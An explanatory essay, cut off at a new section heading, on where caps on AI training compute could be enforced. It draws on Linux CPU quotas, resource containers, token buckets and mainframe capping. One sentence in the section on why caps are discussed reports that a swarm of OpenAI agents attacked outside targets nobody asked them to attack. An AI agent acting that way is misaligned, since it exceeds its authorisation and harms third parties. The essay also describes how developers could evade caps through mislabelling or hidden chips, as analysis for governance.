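# Where to enforce compute caps on AI training: scheduler, cluster or chip

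## What a compute cap limits and where it can be enforced

A compute cap is a binding limit on how much computing an AI developer may use for a stated purpose, usually training new models or doing the research that leads to them. "Compute" means both computing hardware and the amount of calculation it does. The developers of the most capable models run many thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which few companies can make. The amount of calculation that goes into a model is a decent, though far from perfect, guide to what the model will be able to do. For these reasons, and because compute can be counted, people who want to slow AI development tend to start with it.

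A compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use for training, while a compute threshold only triggers legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training a model, and California's frontier AI law sets one at 10²⁶. Developers who cross either threshold take on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but they may still train a model a hundred times larger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that regulators should treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" because training compute is only a rough indicator of danger.

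A misplaced threshold creates needless paperwork, whereas a misplaced cap stops legitimate work or fails to stop dangerous work. Unlike a threshold, a cap also needs an enforcement point, which is a place in the system where software, a device or an official refuses, halts or slows any use above the limit.

### Why caps are under discussion

Calls to slow AI down go back to at least 2023. Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave two reasons for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September. He said that AI had advanced much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Amodei wants independent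 evaluators inside each company, then common limits among developers in democratic countries, then an attempt at a global arrangement. He does not use pacing to mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which also warns that an agreement among rivals to slow down raises serious problems under US antitrust law.

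*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for US legislation and some voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how far it behaves as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is disappointing.

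The delay postpones the start of one job but does not cap compute. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes that something moved,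 because the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei would rather limit capability, by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike these limits on what comes out of training, a compute cap limits what goes in. Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, prefer caps on the compute that goes into AI research. The advantage is that an auditor can measure and check compute. The drawback, which the group concedes in *How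 to pace the US frontier*, is that the pace of progress is an imperfect stand-in for the risk.

### Training, inference and the work in between

Training turns a large set of random numbers, called weights, into a working model. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly. It then repeats this with the next batch. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text and other data, and post-training adjusts the resulting model with smaller, more specialised datasets.

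Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run. But a popular service may have hundreds of millions of users, and over time its inference can exceed the compute of the original training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

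A cap that covers training but not inference is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which involves both. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training step makes whatever scored well more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference, and the chips do much the same work as they would for a paying customer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a system of audited compute reports, therefore classifies rollouts as internal inference, along with a company's coding agents. It counts internal inference as capabilities R&D (research, experiments and training aimed at more capable models) whenever it serves that purpose.

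A developer could also pay another firm to generate the rollouts and send back the graded results. The AI Futures Project would deal with this loophole by having developers agree not to buy AI-generated data. It would also bar them from training on their customers' data, since serving customers can otherwise double as data generation. To tell whether a chip is helping to build the next model, someone therefore has to know where its output goes as well as what it is doing at a given moment.

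A large pretraining run moves at the speed of its slowest chip, which matters for every kind of cap. The run spreads each step over thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes its own slice of the data and calculates how it would adjust the weights. The chips then exchange and average their adjustments, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. If one chip in a 1,000-chip run drops to half speed and the operator does not replace it, the run slows as much as if it had lost 500 chips.

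A cap can slow a whole run by slowing only some of its chips. But if the cap gives each chip its own allowance, much of the total can be wasted, because when one chip runs out early, the others sit idle with allowance they cannot use. Engineers would call this stranded allowance. The constant exchange between chips also needs very fast links, so limiting the links can hold back pretraining. Rollouts need much less of this traffic because each attempt is independent of the others.

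### The units, and one conversion

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on fractional numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has covered, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

The amount of work in a FLOP varies somewhat with the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty counts either the equivalent in 16-bit numbers or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. It also defines the H100-equivalent, a common measure for chips of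 different makes and ages, as 989 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of one Nvidia H100 on 16-bit numbers. This measure leaves out memory, which also affects what a chip can train. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than speed, but they set a separate limit on it.

Dean and Larsen want companies to keep their records in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it is in use. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires knowing the utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Utilisation is never close to 100%, because chips wait for data from memory, for one another, and for engineers to restart crashed runs. It is typically about 40% in documented large runs.

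Take 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, at a slightly generous 50%:

16 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty begins to require approval and monitoring, takes about two weeks. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the treaty would allow anyone, takes about four years. At 40% utilisation, the runs take 18 days and five years. At 50% utilisation, the smaller run uses about 5,600 GPU-hours and the larger about 560,000.

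A cap set in GPU-hours loosens over time as better engineering lets developers get more computation from each chip. A developer that raises its utilisation from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more training for the same allowance. If the cap were set in FLOP, the developer would get the same amount of training, but sooner.

### Four kinds of cap

A compute cap can limit the rate of compute use, the total compute used, the share of a company's compute, or the size of a connected cluster. Each type leaves something different unlimited.

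A rate cap limits FLOP/s but not how long the computation runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example that caps inference at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the peak rate of 100,000 H100s, and training at a total of 10²⁷ FLOP. A machine running at the permitted rate would perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, three times the training limit, so the rate cap alone would not keep training within its limit. A rate cap makes more sense for inference, which has no natural end at which to add up a total.

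A total compute cap can apply to each training run or to a period of time. A cap per run limits the largest single model but not the number of runs, so a developer can do as many experiments below the limit as its chips allow, and has a reason to present one large project as several small ones. A cap per period, such as a number of GPU-hours per quarter, limits all the compute a developer uses in that time but not how the developer divides it, so one very large run may use nearly all of it.

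A share cap limits the percentage of a company's compute that may go to capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen give the example of a company that goes from 66% to 20%, and the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also estimates the effect of a 15% cap. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal instead sets minimum shares for serving customers (for example 70%) and for openly published safety research (25%), which leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities R&D. Under a share cap, companies can keep earning money, and nobody needs to agree on an absolute number of FLOP. But the cap doesn't limit the absolute amount of compute used for capabilities R&D, so a company that doubles its chips can double that amount, and a large company capped at 15% may still do far more of this research than a small rival with no cap.

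A cap on cluster size limits how many chips may work together over fast links. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require any set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. It would not limit the number of smaller clusters or how long they run, on the reasoning that a forbidden training run on so few chips would take too long to be worth attempting. This is convincing for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take four years on 16 H100s. It is less convincing for further training of existing models, where the treaty's limit is 10²³ FLOP, because the same 16 chips would reach that in about five months.

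Better algorithms erode all of these. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. At that pace, a developer under a fixed cap would after three years get results that would have required 16 times as much compute at the start, and the estimate predates the acceleration that worries Amodei. A cap may also slow progress less than its headline number suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a developer that gives up a large part of its compute loses a smaller part of its progress.

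### What counts towards the limit

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs, fine-tuning and data generation. This is adequate for charting historical trends, but a cap based on the same measure would be ineffective because a developer could stay under it by moving work out of the final run.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for making a compute count harder to game. The principles were written for thresholds, but a cap gives developers a stronger reason to undercount, because a developer that reaches it has to stop. The paper starts from the principle that the count should include all the compute used on the project. That covers data preparation, the training of any larger "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learned from (distillation),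 abandoned branches, and even multiplications by zero, which the hardware performs although they contribute nothing in theory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out abandoned branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues regard that as a loophole, and their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million did not include training its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1.

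They allow two exemptions. The first is for models and data that others have already released openly, partly because nobody can reliably reconstruct how much compute went into them. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as exempt, regulators could still count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. The second is for work done only to reduce risks to society, provided that it does not also make the model more capable. Dean and Larsen similarly count research that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, so this rule will matter a lot and cause many disputes.

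The remaining principles concern procedure. Developers may estimate what they cannot measure, but must file an itemised report that an auditor can check. Cost and compute should have separate limits, because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model. Regulators should also revise the limits regularly, which is hard to dispute because better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the same limits.

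An exemption for open models has a different effect under a cap than under a threshold. Aguirre's counting rule has no such exemption in its examples, so the total for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used to train the original. Under that rule, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make it illegal to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With the exemption in Casper and colleagues' rule, anyone could download the model and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training under the same cap. The draft treaty's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is an attempt at a compromise, though a small cluster can reach it in five months.

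The rules a compute cap needs depend on what it limits. A cap on each training run needs a rule for where one model's training begins and ends. A cap on research's share of a company's compute, or on its total research compute per period, can do without that rule because all of the company's research counts toward the same limit. Either of these caps needs a rule for telling research from other uses of compute.

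### From the scheduler down to the power supply

The scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines and when, is the enforcement point closest to the researcher. Large clusters already use schedulers to share out chips, often with a quota for each team, so a cap can be another quota. The scheduler receives the user's name and the job's label and can refuse a job before it starts, but it belongs to the company that the cap is meant to restrain.

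A cap can also be enforced through company records. The company logs what it ran, an auditor compares the logs with other evidence, and the company is penalized if the total exceeds the cap. Records can carry much more detail than a scheduler's queue, including whether a job's output went into training. The weakness is that nothing stops the job from running, so enforcement comes after the compute has been used.

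The network is the first point where a limit can be physical. An operator or regulator can divide a data centre into pods, small groups of chips with fast links inside and a slow, controlled link to the outside. Pretraining requires chips to exchange data constantly, so a slow link holds it back without anyone having to read the company's code.

A chip can enforce a limit through a usage licence or throttling. A usage licence is a signed permission to do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip needs a new licence. Throttling slows the chip or pauses it at intervals. Both methods depend on security features that can withstand an owner with physical access and plenty of time, and older chips mostly lack these features. A chip can count its operations well enough, but it has no good way to identify their purpose.

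The lowest-level caps limit the power a site may draw or the number of chips a company or country may have. These limits are crude because they apply to a hospital's chatbot as well as a frontier training run. Their effect on training is also the hardest to dispute, because training needs both chips and electricity.

Near the top of this list, the enforcer can tell a research job from a customer's but has to rely on the company for the information. Near the bottom, it relies on the company much less but learns little about what the compute is for. Proposals for international agreements, whose parties do not trust one another, tend to favour measures near the bottom. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals into categories, none of which is the scheduler. Five proposals include limits on bandwidth or latency between chips, five include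 reporting of compute use, three include licences in the chip's firmware, and two include limits on the chip's speed or precision.

### Judging an enforcement point

One way to compare enforcement points is by how much permitted work they hold back. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, and a cap allows it 200 chips' worth of capabilities R&D. A scheduler can hold research to 200 chips, give customers the other 800, and lend out the 200 too when researchers have nothing to run. Such a system is work-conserving, meaning that no chip sits idle while permitted work is waiting. A limit in the chip that cannot distinguish research from customer service has to slow both. Some chips would be idle even without a cap, because they are spares, under repair, or in new racks that have not started work. This ordinary idleness is 7% in Dean and Larsen's illustration, and only idleness above the ordinary level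 is caused by enforcement.

A cap should also be judged by how a developer could get around it and how much compute that would yield. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that developers could evade essentially any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcer's task into three parts: stopping violations on the chips it controls, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding the chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other building.

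Which evasions matter therefore depends on how high the cap is. Sixteen hidden H100s at 50% utilisation do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is a quarter of the draft treaty's limit for a single run but only 1/4,000 of Aguirre's.

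## How operating systems limit computing time

An operating system is the software that controls a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. Its core, the kernel, has its own scheduler, which decides many times a second what each processor runs next. A cap on AI training would ration chips among jobs over weeks or months, while a kernel rations processors among programs over thousandths of a second, but many of the problems are the same. Engineers have run into them on production systems and fixed some only in the last few years.

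### Weights and quotas

A kernel can divide processor time by weight or by quota. A weight sets a program's share relative to others and matters only when programs compete for time. Turner, Rao and Rao (2010), in *CPU bandwidth control for CFS*, give the example of three groups of programs on a Linux machine, each with a weight of 1,024. (CFS, the Completely Fair Scheduler, was then the standard Linux scheduler.) When all three groups have work to do, each gets a third of the time. If a fourth group with a weight of 2,048 becomes active, it gets 40% and the others drop to 20% each. If only one group has work to do, it can use all the processor time.

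Weights protect a group's share of a busy machine but don't limit what it uses when the machine has spare capacity. A quota does this by capping the group's processor time in each period, whatever the other groups are doing. Turner and his co-authors, who worked at Google and IBM, wanted quotas because cloud customers pay for a specific amount of computing and the provider has no interest in giving them more. Operators also wanted to know in advance the most that any one group could use.

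A scheduler is work-conserving if it never leaves a processor idle while a program is ready to run on it. A scheduler that uses only weights is work-conserving, but one that enforces quotas is not, because the kernel stops a group that has used up its quota even if the processors are otherwise idle. Suppose a program needs 200 milliseconds of processor time to answer a request, and its quota is 40 milliseconds in every 100. It runs for 40 milliseconds, waits for 60, and repeats this until it finishes after 440 milliseconds, compared with 200 on an idle machine without the quota.

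Under a compute cap, idle chips are wasteful only when there is permitted work they could be doing. If a company's researchers have used up their allowance and no customer wants the chips, the chips are idle because the cap is working. But if the researchers still have allowance and cannot use it, the enforcement system is wasting compute that the cap allows.

### How Linux enforces a quota

According to *CFS Bandwidth Control* in the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator limits a group of programs by setting a quota of processor time and the period it covers. The period is 100 milliseconds by default and can range from one millisecond to one second. A quota of 200 milliseconds per 100-millisecond period allows the group two processors' worth of time. A group has no quota unless an administrator sets one.

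At the start of each period, the kernel fills a shared pool with the group's quota. When one of the group's programs starts to run on a processor, the kernel moves a slice of time, 5 milliseconds by default, from the pool to that processor's local store. The program's running time comes out of the local store, and when that is empty the kernel fetches another slice. Once the pool is empty too, the kernel throttles the group's programs on that processor, which means it stops them until the next period begins.

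The slices are a compromise between two simpler designs that scale badly. An earlier version of the Linux quota, posted in 2009, gave each processor its own allowance and let it borrow from the others. This scheme came from the part of Linux that handles real-time programs, which may use 95% of the machine by default, so a processor that ran short needed to borrow only a little. With a small quota, a processor had to lock the records of many others in turn and take a fraction of whatever time each had left. A single central count would have been simpler, but on a large machine every processor would have had to wait to update it. With slices, a processor mostly draws on its own store of time and only occasionally takes more from the shared pool.

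Turner and his co-authors tested the design on a 16-processor machine, with limits ranging from one processor's worth of time to all 16. The programs received very nearly the intended amounts, and accuracy improved as the period grew from 100 to 500 milliseconds. The bookkeeping reduced throughput by 1% to 3% in a benchmark chosen to exercise the scheduler heavily, so counting processor time adds little overhead, at least when the software that counts it also controls the processors.

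Groups can be nested. No group's quota may be larger than its parent's, but the quotas of several groups may add up to more than the parent has. For example, a parent with a quota of four processors could contain three groups with quotas of two each, and any two of them could run at full speed while the third is idle. If all three are busy, they use up the parent's quota and the kernel stops them all, even though each has some of its own quota left. Nesting recovers some of the efficiency of weights while keeping a firm limit on the total.

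A group normally loses any quota it has not used by the end of the period. A newer burst setting, documented in 2021 by Chang, an engineer at Alibaba, lets the group carry some of it forward. With a quota of 20 milliseconds in every 50 and a burst allowance of 10, a group that has saved enough unused quota can run for 30 milliseconds in one period. Its long-run average stays within the quota because the extra time comes only from what it saved earlier. However, bursts from several groups may coincide and delay one another. If two groups each stay within their ordinary quota 95% of the time, independently of each other, both will need more in the same period only 0.25% of the time.

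### Two processors' worth, gone in 25 milliseconds

A quota limits how much time a group uses but not how many processors it uses at once. Take a group with the quota of 200 milliseconds per 100-millisecond period, and give it eight busy threads (parts of a program that can run at the same time) on eight processors. Together they use eight milliseconds of quota in every millisecond of clock time:

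200 ÷ 8 = 25 milliseconds

The pool holds 40 slices of 5 milliseconds each, which allows 200 of the 800 milliseconds of work that eight processors could supply in a 100-millisecond period. With eight threads running, each processor draws five slices, and the pool is empty after 25 milliseconds. All eight threads then wait for the remaining 75 milliseconds, even if the machine is otherwise idle. Two threads would use the same quota over the full period without stopping.

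Throttling hardly matters to a calculation that runs all night, but it matters a great deal to a service that has to answer people quickly. *The container throttling problem*, an excerpt from a 2019 internal Twitter document by Mackey and Luu, describes the company's largest service, which had a quota of 20 processors. In a load test, it began to miss its response-time targets while using about eight processors on average, or 40% of its quota. Short spikes above 20 used up its allotted processor time, and requests that arrived afterwards had to wait. When the engineers reduced the number of threads, the service handled 1.6 times the load, and about twice the load in later tests. Most of Twitter's processor-heavy services failed at around half their quota, so their teams reserved more machines than the work required.

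*CPU-Limits kill Performance* (2025) argues that CPU quotas are often redundant in modern data centres, where the software that places programs on machines never reserves more than a machine can supply, so weights are enough to protect each program from its neighbours. Twitter, however, switched from weights to quotas because the owners of services could not predict how they would perform once the machine filled up. Mackey and Luu also knew of at least one company that had turned quotas off to stop throttling and then suffered severe incidents under load.

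The case against quotas is reasonable when the aim is to protect programs from one another, but not when it is to cap compute, because a cap is meant to limit research even when nobody else wants the chips. Weights would let researchers use every chip that customers left idle, which could be most of them in a quiet week.

### Allowance stranded on the wrong processor

Turner and his co-authors warned in 2010 that dividing quota into slices could leave some of it "stranded" on a processor with nothing left to run. In 2018, stranded quota slowed web services at several companies.

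Some applications at Indeed, which runs a job-search site, had become slow to respond, and the kernel was throttling them heavily even though they were using much less than their CPU quotas. Dave Chiluk, an engineer there, describes the investigation in *Unthrottled*, two posts Indeed published in December 2019. The fix cut one application's worst response time from more than two seconds to 30 milliseconds.

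Chiluk explains the cause in the second part of Indeed's *Unthrottled*. When a program paused, the kernel returned the unused part of its slice to the shared pool, except for one millisecond, which it left behind so that the program could resume without drawing from the pool again if it soon woke up. That millisecond expired at the end of the period. A web application may have hundreds of threads that each run briefly on a different processor, so these remnants add up. On a machine with 88 processors, as much as 87 milliseconds could be unavailable in each 100-millisecond period, which is nearly the full capacity of one processor. The size of the slices made the problem worse, because a quota of 100 milliseconds contains only 20 of them. Once 20 processors had drawn one each, threads on the other 68 had to wait until some of the time was returned to the pool.

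The rule that made leftover time expire had been in the kernel for years, but because of a faulty clock comparison, it almost never took effect on Indeed's machines. In 2018, kernel developers corrected the comparison to fix a different, rarer kind of throttling. The correction was valid, but complaints began once it made the quota as strict as its designers had intended.

Chiluk and other developers tried several repairs:

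- Carrying the expired time over to the next period made all the processors rush to the pool at the moment it refilled.
- Letting administrators set the expiry separately from the period allowed some applications to use far more than their quota in some periods.
- Returning the last millisecond to the pool as well caused too much contention for the lock that guards it.
- Leaving the time where it was and reclaiming it only when another processor ran short was slow on machines with many processors.

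The developers eventually removed the expiry. A group can now exceed its quota in a single period by about one millisecond per processor, but only by using time left over from earlier. On the 88-processor machine, a group with a quota of 100 milliseconds could in the worst case use about 88 milliseconds extra in one period, but over an hour that excess would be about 0.002% of its quota. The change made the limit less precise over a tenth of a second, where few users needed precision, and let each affected application use most of a processor's worth of time that it had been losing.

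### Stopping a program that others are waiting for

A kernel can also cause problems by stopping a program at the wrong moment. Programs lock shared data while they read or change it so that other programs can't alter it partway through. Until 2025, Linux throttled a group by taking all its tasks off the processor's queue at once. A task that held a lock or was waiting for one could not continue until the next period.

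Lu (2025), in *Defer throttle when task exits to user*, describes a problem with quotas on machines at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A task ran out of quota while holding a lock on shared data it was reading. Another task that wanted to change the data had to wait for the lock, and all later readers had to wait behind the second task. This blocked programs that still had plenty of quota, and sometimes the whole system hung.

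The remedy, which Schneider (2025) sets out in *sched/fair*, was to wait for a safe point before stopping a task. The kernel marks the group as out of time but lets each task finish whatever it is doing inside the kernel. The task stops just before it returns to its own code, when it holds none of the kernel's locks. The change went into Linux 6.18, and *Scheduler updates for v6.18* (Molnar, 2025) lists it first among the changes to ordinary scheduling.

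Stopping tasks at a safe point makes the limit slightly less exact. Tasks stop one at a time, so a group may be partly throttled for a while, and Lu discusses three ways of counting that time without strongly preferring any of them. The revised kernel does not restart a group on a processor until its balance there is above zero, so any overrun is deducted from the group's later allowance. The scheme assumes that tasks do not spend long inside the kernel, which is normally true because the code they run there is the kernel's rather than their own.

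### Charging the right account

An accurate quota still fails if the system charges work to the wrong party. In the 1990s, operating systems generally kept one account per process (a running program with its own memory). *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) showed that this suited web servers badly. A single server process might handle thousands of connections for different customers, with no way to tell the kernel which customer it was working for. A single request might also pass through several processes, each with its own account. The kernel itself did much of the work as data arrived from the network, and charged it to whichever process was running at the time or to no process at all.

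A resource container is an account for one activity, such as answering one customer's request, and is separate from the program doing the work. When a thread starts work on that activity, it attaches itself to the container, and the kernel charges the container for everything that follows, including the kernel's own work for that activity. When the thread turns to another customer, it switches containers. If a second program takes over part of the request, the first program can pass the container to it.

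Containers were built into a commercial version of Unix and tested on a web server. The server delivered stored pages, which takes little processor time, but it also received slow requests that each started a separate program and used about two seconds of processor time. On the unmodified system, four slow requests at once left the main server with 40% of the processor and cut its delivery of stored pages to 44% of the maximum. A parent container then limited all the slow requests together to 30% of the processor in one test and 10% in another. The limits held almost exactly, and the delivery of stored pages stayed nearly constant as the number of slow requests rose from one to five. Creating a container or switching between containers took one to three millionths of a second, compared with 338 millionths for a simple page request.

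These results show that an operating system can measure and cap the computing time used for a purpose, not just by a program, as long as programs label their work accurately. The application decides which container each thread belongs to. In the published design, a process can even detach a container from its parent, which frees it from the parent's limit. Banga and his co-authors wrote that a practical version would need rules about who may change what, but had no room to discuss them. This matters little for a web server, because its owner wants the accounts to be right. But a company that wants its research to look like customer service has a reason to mislabel its work.

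### Token buckets, and soft and hard limits

Linux refills a group's allowance all at once, at the start of each period. A token bucket refills steadily. Tokens arrive at a fixed rate and collect in a bucket of fixed size, and once the bucket is full, any further tokens are lost. Each unit of use costs one token. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses or delays further use until more tokens arrive. If the rate is *r* and the bucket holds *b*, the most that anyone can use in a time *t* is

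*b* + *r* × *t*

Internet routers commonly limit traffic with a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a fixed rate and can be saved up to a maximum. The same method would work for chips. Suppose a research team receives 200 GPU-hours every hour and can save up to 2,000. Starting with a full balance, it could run 1,000 chips for two and a half hours, using 800 GPU-hours of its saved allowance each hour, and would then be back to 200 chips. It could use up to 6,800 GPU-hours that day, 42% more than the steady rate allows. Over a 90-day quarter, the full balance would add less than half a percent.

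A hard limit stops all use above it, while a soft limit allows some excess under stated conditions, such as for a short time or while nobody else needs the machine. The token bucket in this example is a soft limit over an afternoon but practically a hard one over a quarter. Linux can combine the two by using weights to divide processor time when the machine is busy and setting a quota above the normal share. Mackey and Luu considered a quota of twice each service's reservation, so that services could borrow idle processors up to a known ceiling.

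### One total across many sites

A large AI developer has chips in many data centres, so a cap on the whole company needs either one central meter or several that cooperate. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, studied the same problem for network traffic. In their example, a provider wants to limit one customer to 100 megabits per second across ten sites. If each site allows the full 100, the customer could reach 1,000. If each site allows only 10, the total stays within the limit, but the customer can use its full allowance only when its traffic is split equally among the sites. Otherwise, busy sites cannot use the allowance left over at quiet ones, a problem Linux also had when it divided allowance among processors.

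The authors built two systems in which the sites share one total. Each site measures its own demand and every fraction of a second sends the figure to a few other sites, chosen at random, so that every site has a running estimate of the whole. In the simpler system, all the sites then discard the same fraction of their traffic:

(total demand − limit) ÷ total demand

If demand is 125 and the limit is 100, each site drops 20%. The second system instead shifts shares of the limit between sites. Each site has its own token bucket and sets the bucket's refill rate according to how many of its data transfers could go faster if the site allowed it.

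Both systems worked with two sites. With more than 50, the simpler one could no longer keep total traffic within the limit, because its estimates went out of date too quickly. The second held a limit of 50 megabits per second across 490 simulated sites, and its messages took up less than 3% of that amount. It was also tested on ten real servers across North America with a total limit of five megabits per second. When demand shifted to four of the servers, fixed shares would have allowed those four only two megabits per second in total. The shared limit let them use all five, although the total occasionally went over the limit briefly.

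Distance limits how well this can work, because a site cannot react to a change elsewhere until information about it arrives. This delay was a serious constraint for network traffic, which changes within milliseconds, but it would be a minor one for a compute cap. If the cap covers three months and the sites exchange figures hourly, each site's information is out of date by at most about 1/2,000 of the period.

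Lost connections are a greater worry. If ten sites lose contact and each acts as if it were alone, together they may use ten times the limit. Raghavan's group proposed that a site should reduce its limit by one tenth of the total for every other site it can no longer reach. A site that is completely cut off then keeps a tenth, and the total stays within the limit, though some of the allowance goes unused. This method handles accidents but not deceit, and the group left hostile participants to future work. If a site reported less traffic than it had, the others would calculate too low a total and let too much through.

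### Three places to cap a mainframe

Mainframe operators limited computing time for groups of users long before Linux existed. Banga and his co-authors cite systems from the 1970s and early 1980s that counted all of one user's programs together and limited their total use over hundreds of minutes or longer. That period is much closer to the timescale of a compute cap than the tenth of a second Linux uses.

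IBM's modern mainframes can limit computing at three levels. One machine usually runs several operating systems, each in its own partition. IBM's mainframe operating system, z/OS, can track a partition's average use over the previous four hours and trigger a cap when the average passes a set figure. Customers use this cap mainly to save money, because IBM bases many of its software charges on the average. Below the operating system, the built-in software that divides the machine into partitions can enforce a fixed ceiling on any partition at all times, whatever operating system the partition runs. At the lowest level, IBM sells machines whose general-purpose processors run below full speed, and customers can later pay to speed them up without replacing the hardware.

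The rolling average is the loosest of the three, and it can overshoot its limit. Suppose a partition is limited to an average of 100 units over four hours and has been idle for that long. It could run at 300 units for 80 minutes before its average reached 100. If the system then held it to 100 units, the average would keep rising as the idle hours dropped out of the four-hour window, and would peak at about 167 units, two thirds above the limit. Whoever enforces a compute cap based on a rolling average would have to cut a developer to below the limit after a burst or accept such peaks.

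A slower processor cannot exceed the cap, but it slows every program running on it, urgent or not. The layer between the processor and the operating system can set different limits for different partitions, but it has no information about the programs inside them. Only the operating system can distinguish between programs and limit specific ones.

### What a compute cap can borrow

The most useful lesson from Linux is to keep the allowance in a shared pool. This matters even more for AI training than for web services, because a large run needs all its chips at every step. Suppose that 1,000 chips each have their own allowance of 100 hours, and that one of them has already used 80 hours on an earlier job. Unless the operator can replace that chip, a run across all 1,000 stops after 20 hours and leaves 79,920 GPU-hours unused, or 80% of what was available when it started. With a shared pool,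 the run could continue for nearly 100 hours. Any scheme that licenses work chip by chip has to handle these uneven balances.

Regulators should also consider peak use when they choose the period for a cap. A company with 1,000 chips and a research allowance equal to running 200 of them continuously could put all 1,000 on research and use up a 90-day allowance in 18 days. That may be acceptable if the aim is to slow research overall, but preventing very large training runs requires a shorter period or a separate limit on how many chips research may use at once.

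A small overrun does little harm if the rules limit its size and deduct it from the next allowance. A cap could let a training job continue to its next checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from which it can resume, instead of killing it and losing the work done since the last one. Linux can rely on tasks to reach a safe point soon because they are running the kernel's own code. But a training job's developers decide when it saves a checkpoint, so a cap that waits for one also needs a maximum delay.

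Resource containers could be used to track compute separately when one model both answers customers and generates rollouts. Each request would need a label identifying who it is for, and someone would have to be able to check that label.

A compute cap on AI training differs from an operating system's time limit in who controls it. Processor hardware prevents ordinary programs from altering the kernel, so a program that has run out of time cannot grant itself more, although the machine's owner can. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator removes a quota by entering a negative number, and any change to a group's quota settings immediately releases the group if the kernel has stopped it. Under a compute cap, the developer is the party being limited but also administers the machines, so it can change the setting, install a scheduler that counts differently, label research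 as something else, or use machines that the scheduler does not manage.

Indeed and Twitter investigated their quotas because errors in them were slowing their own services, and Indeed's fix then went to all Linux users. A developer under a compute cap would be just as quick to report an error that reduced its allowance, but would have little reason to report one that increased it.

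## Setting the cap in the cluster scheduler

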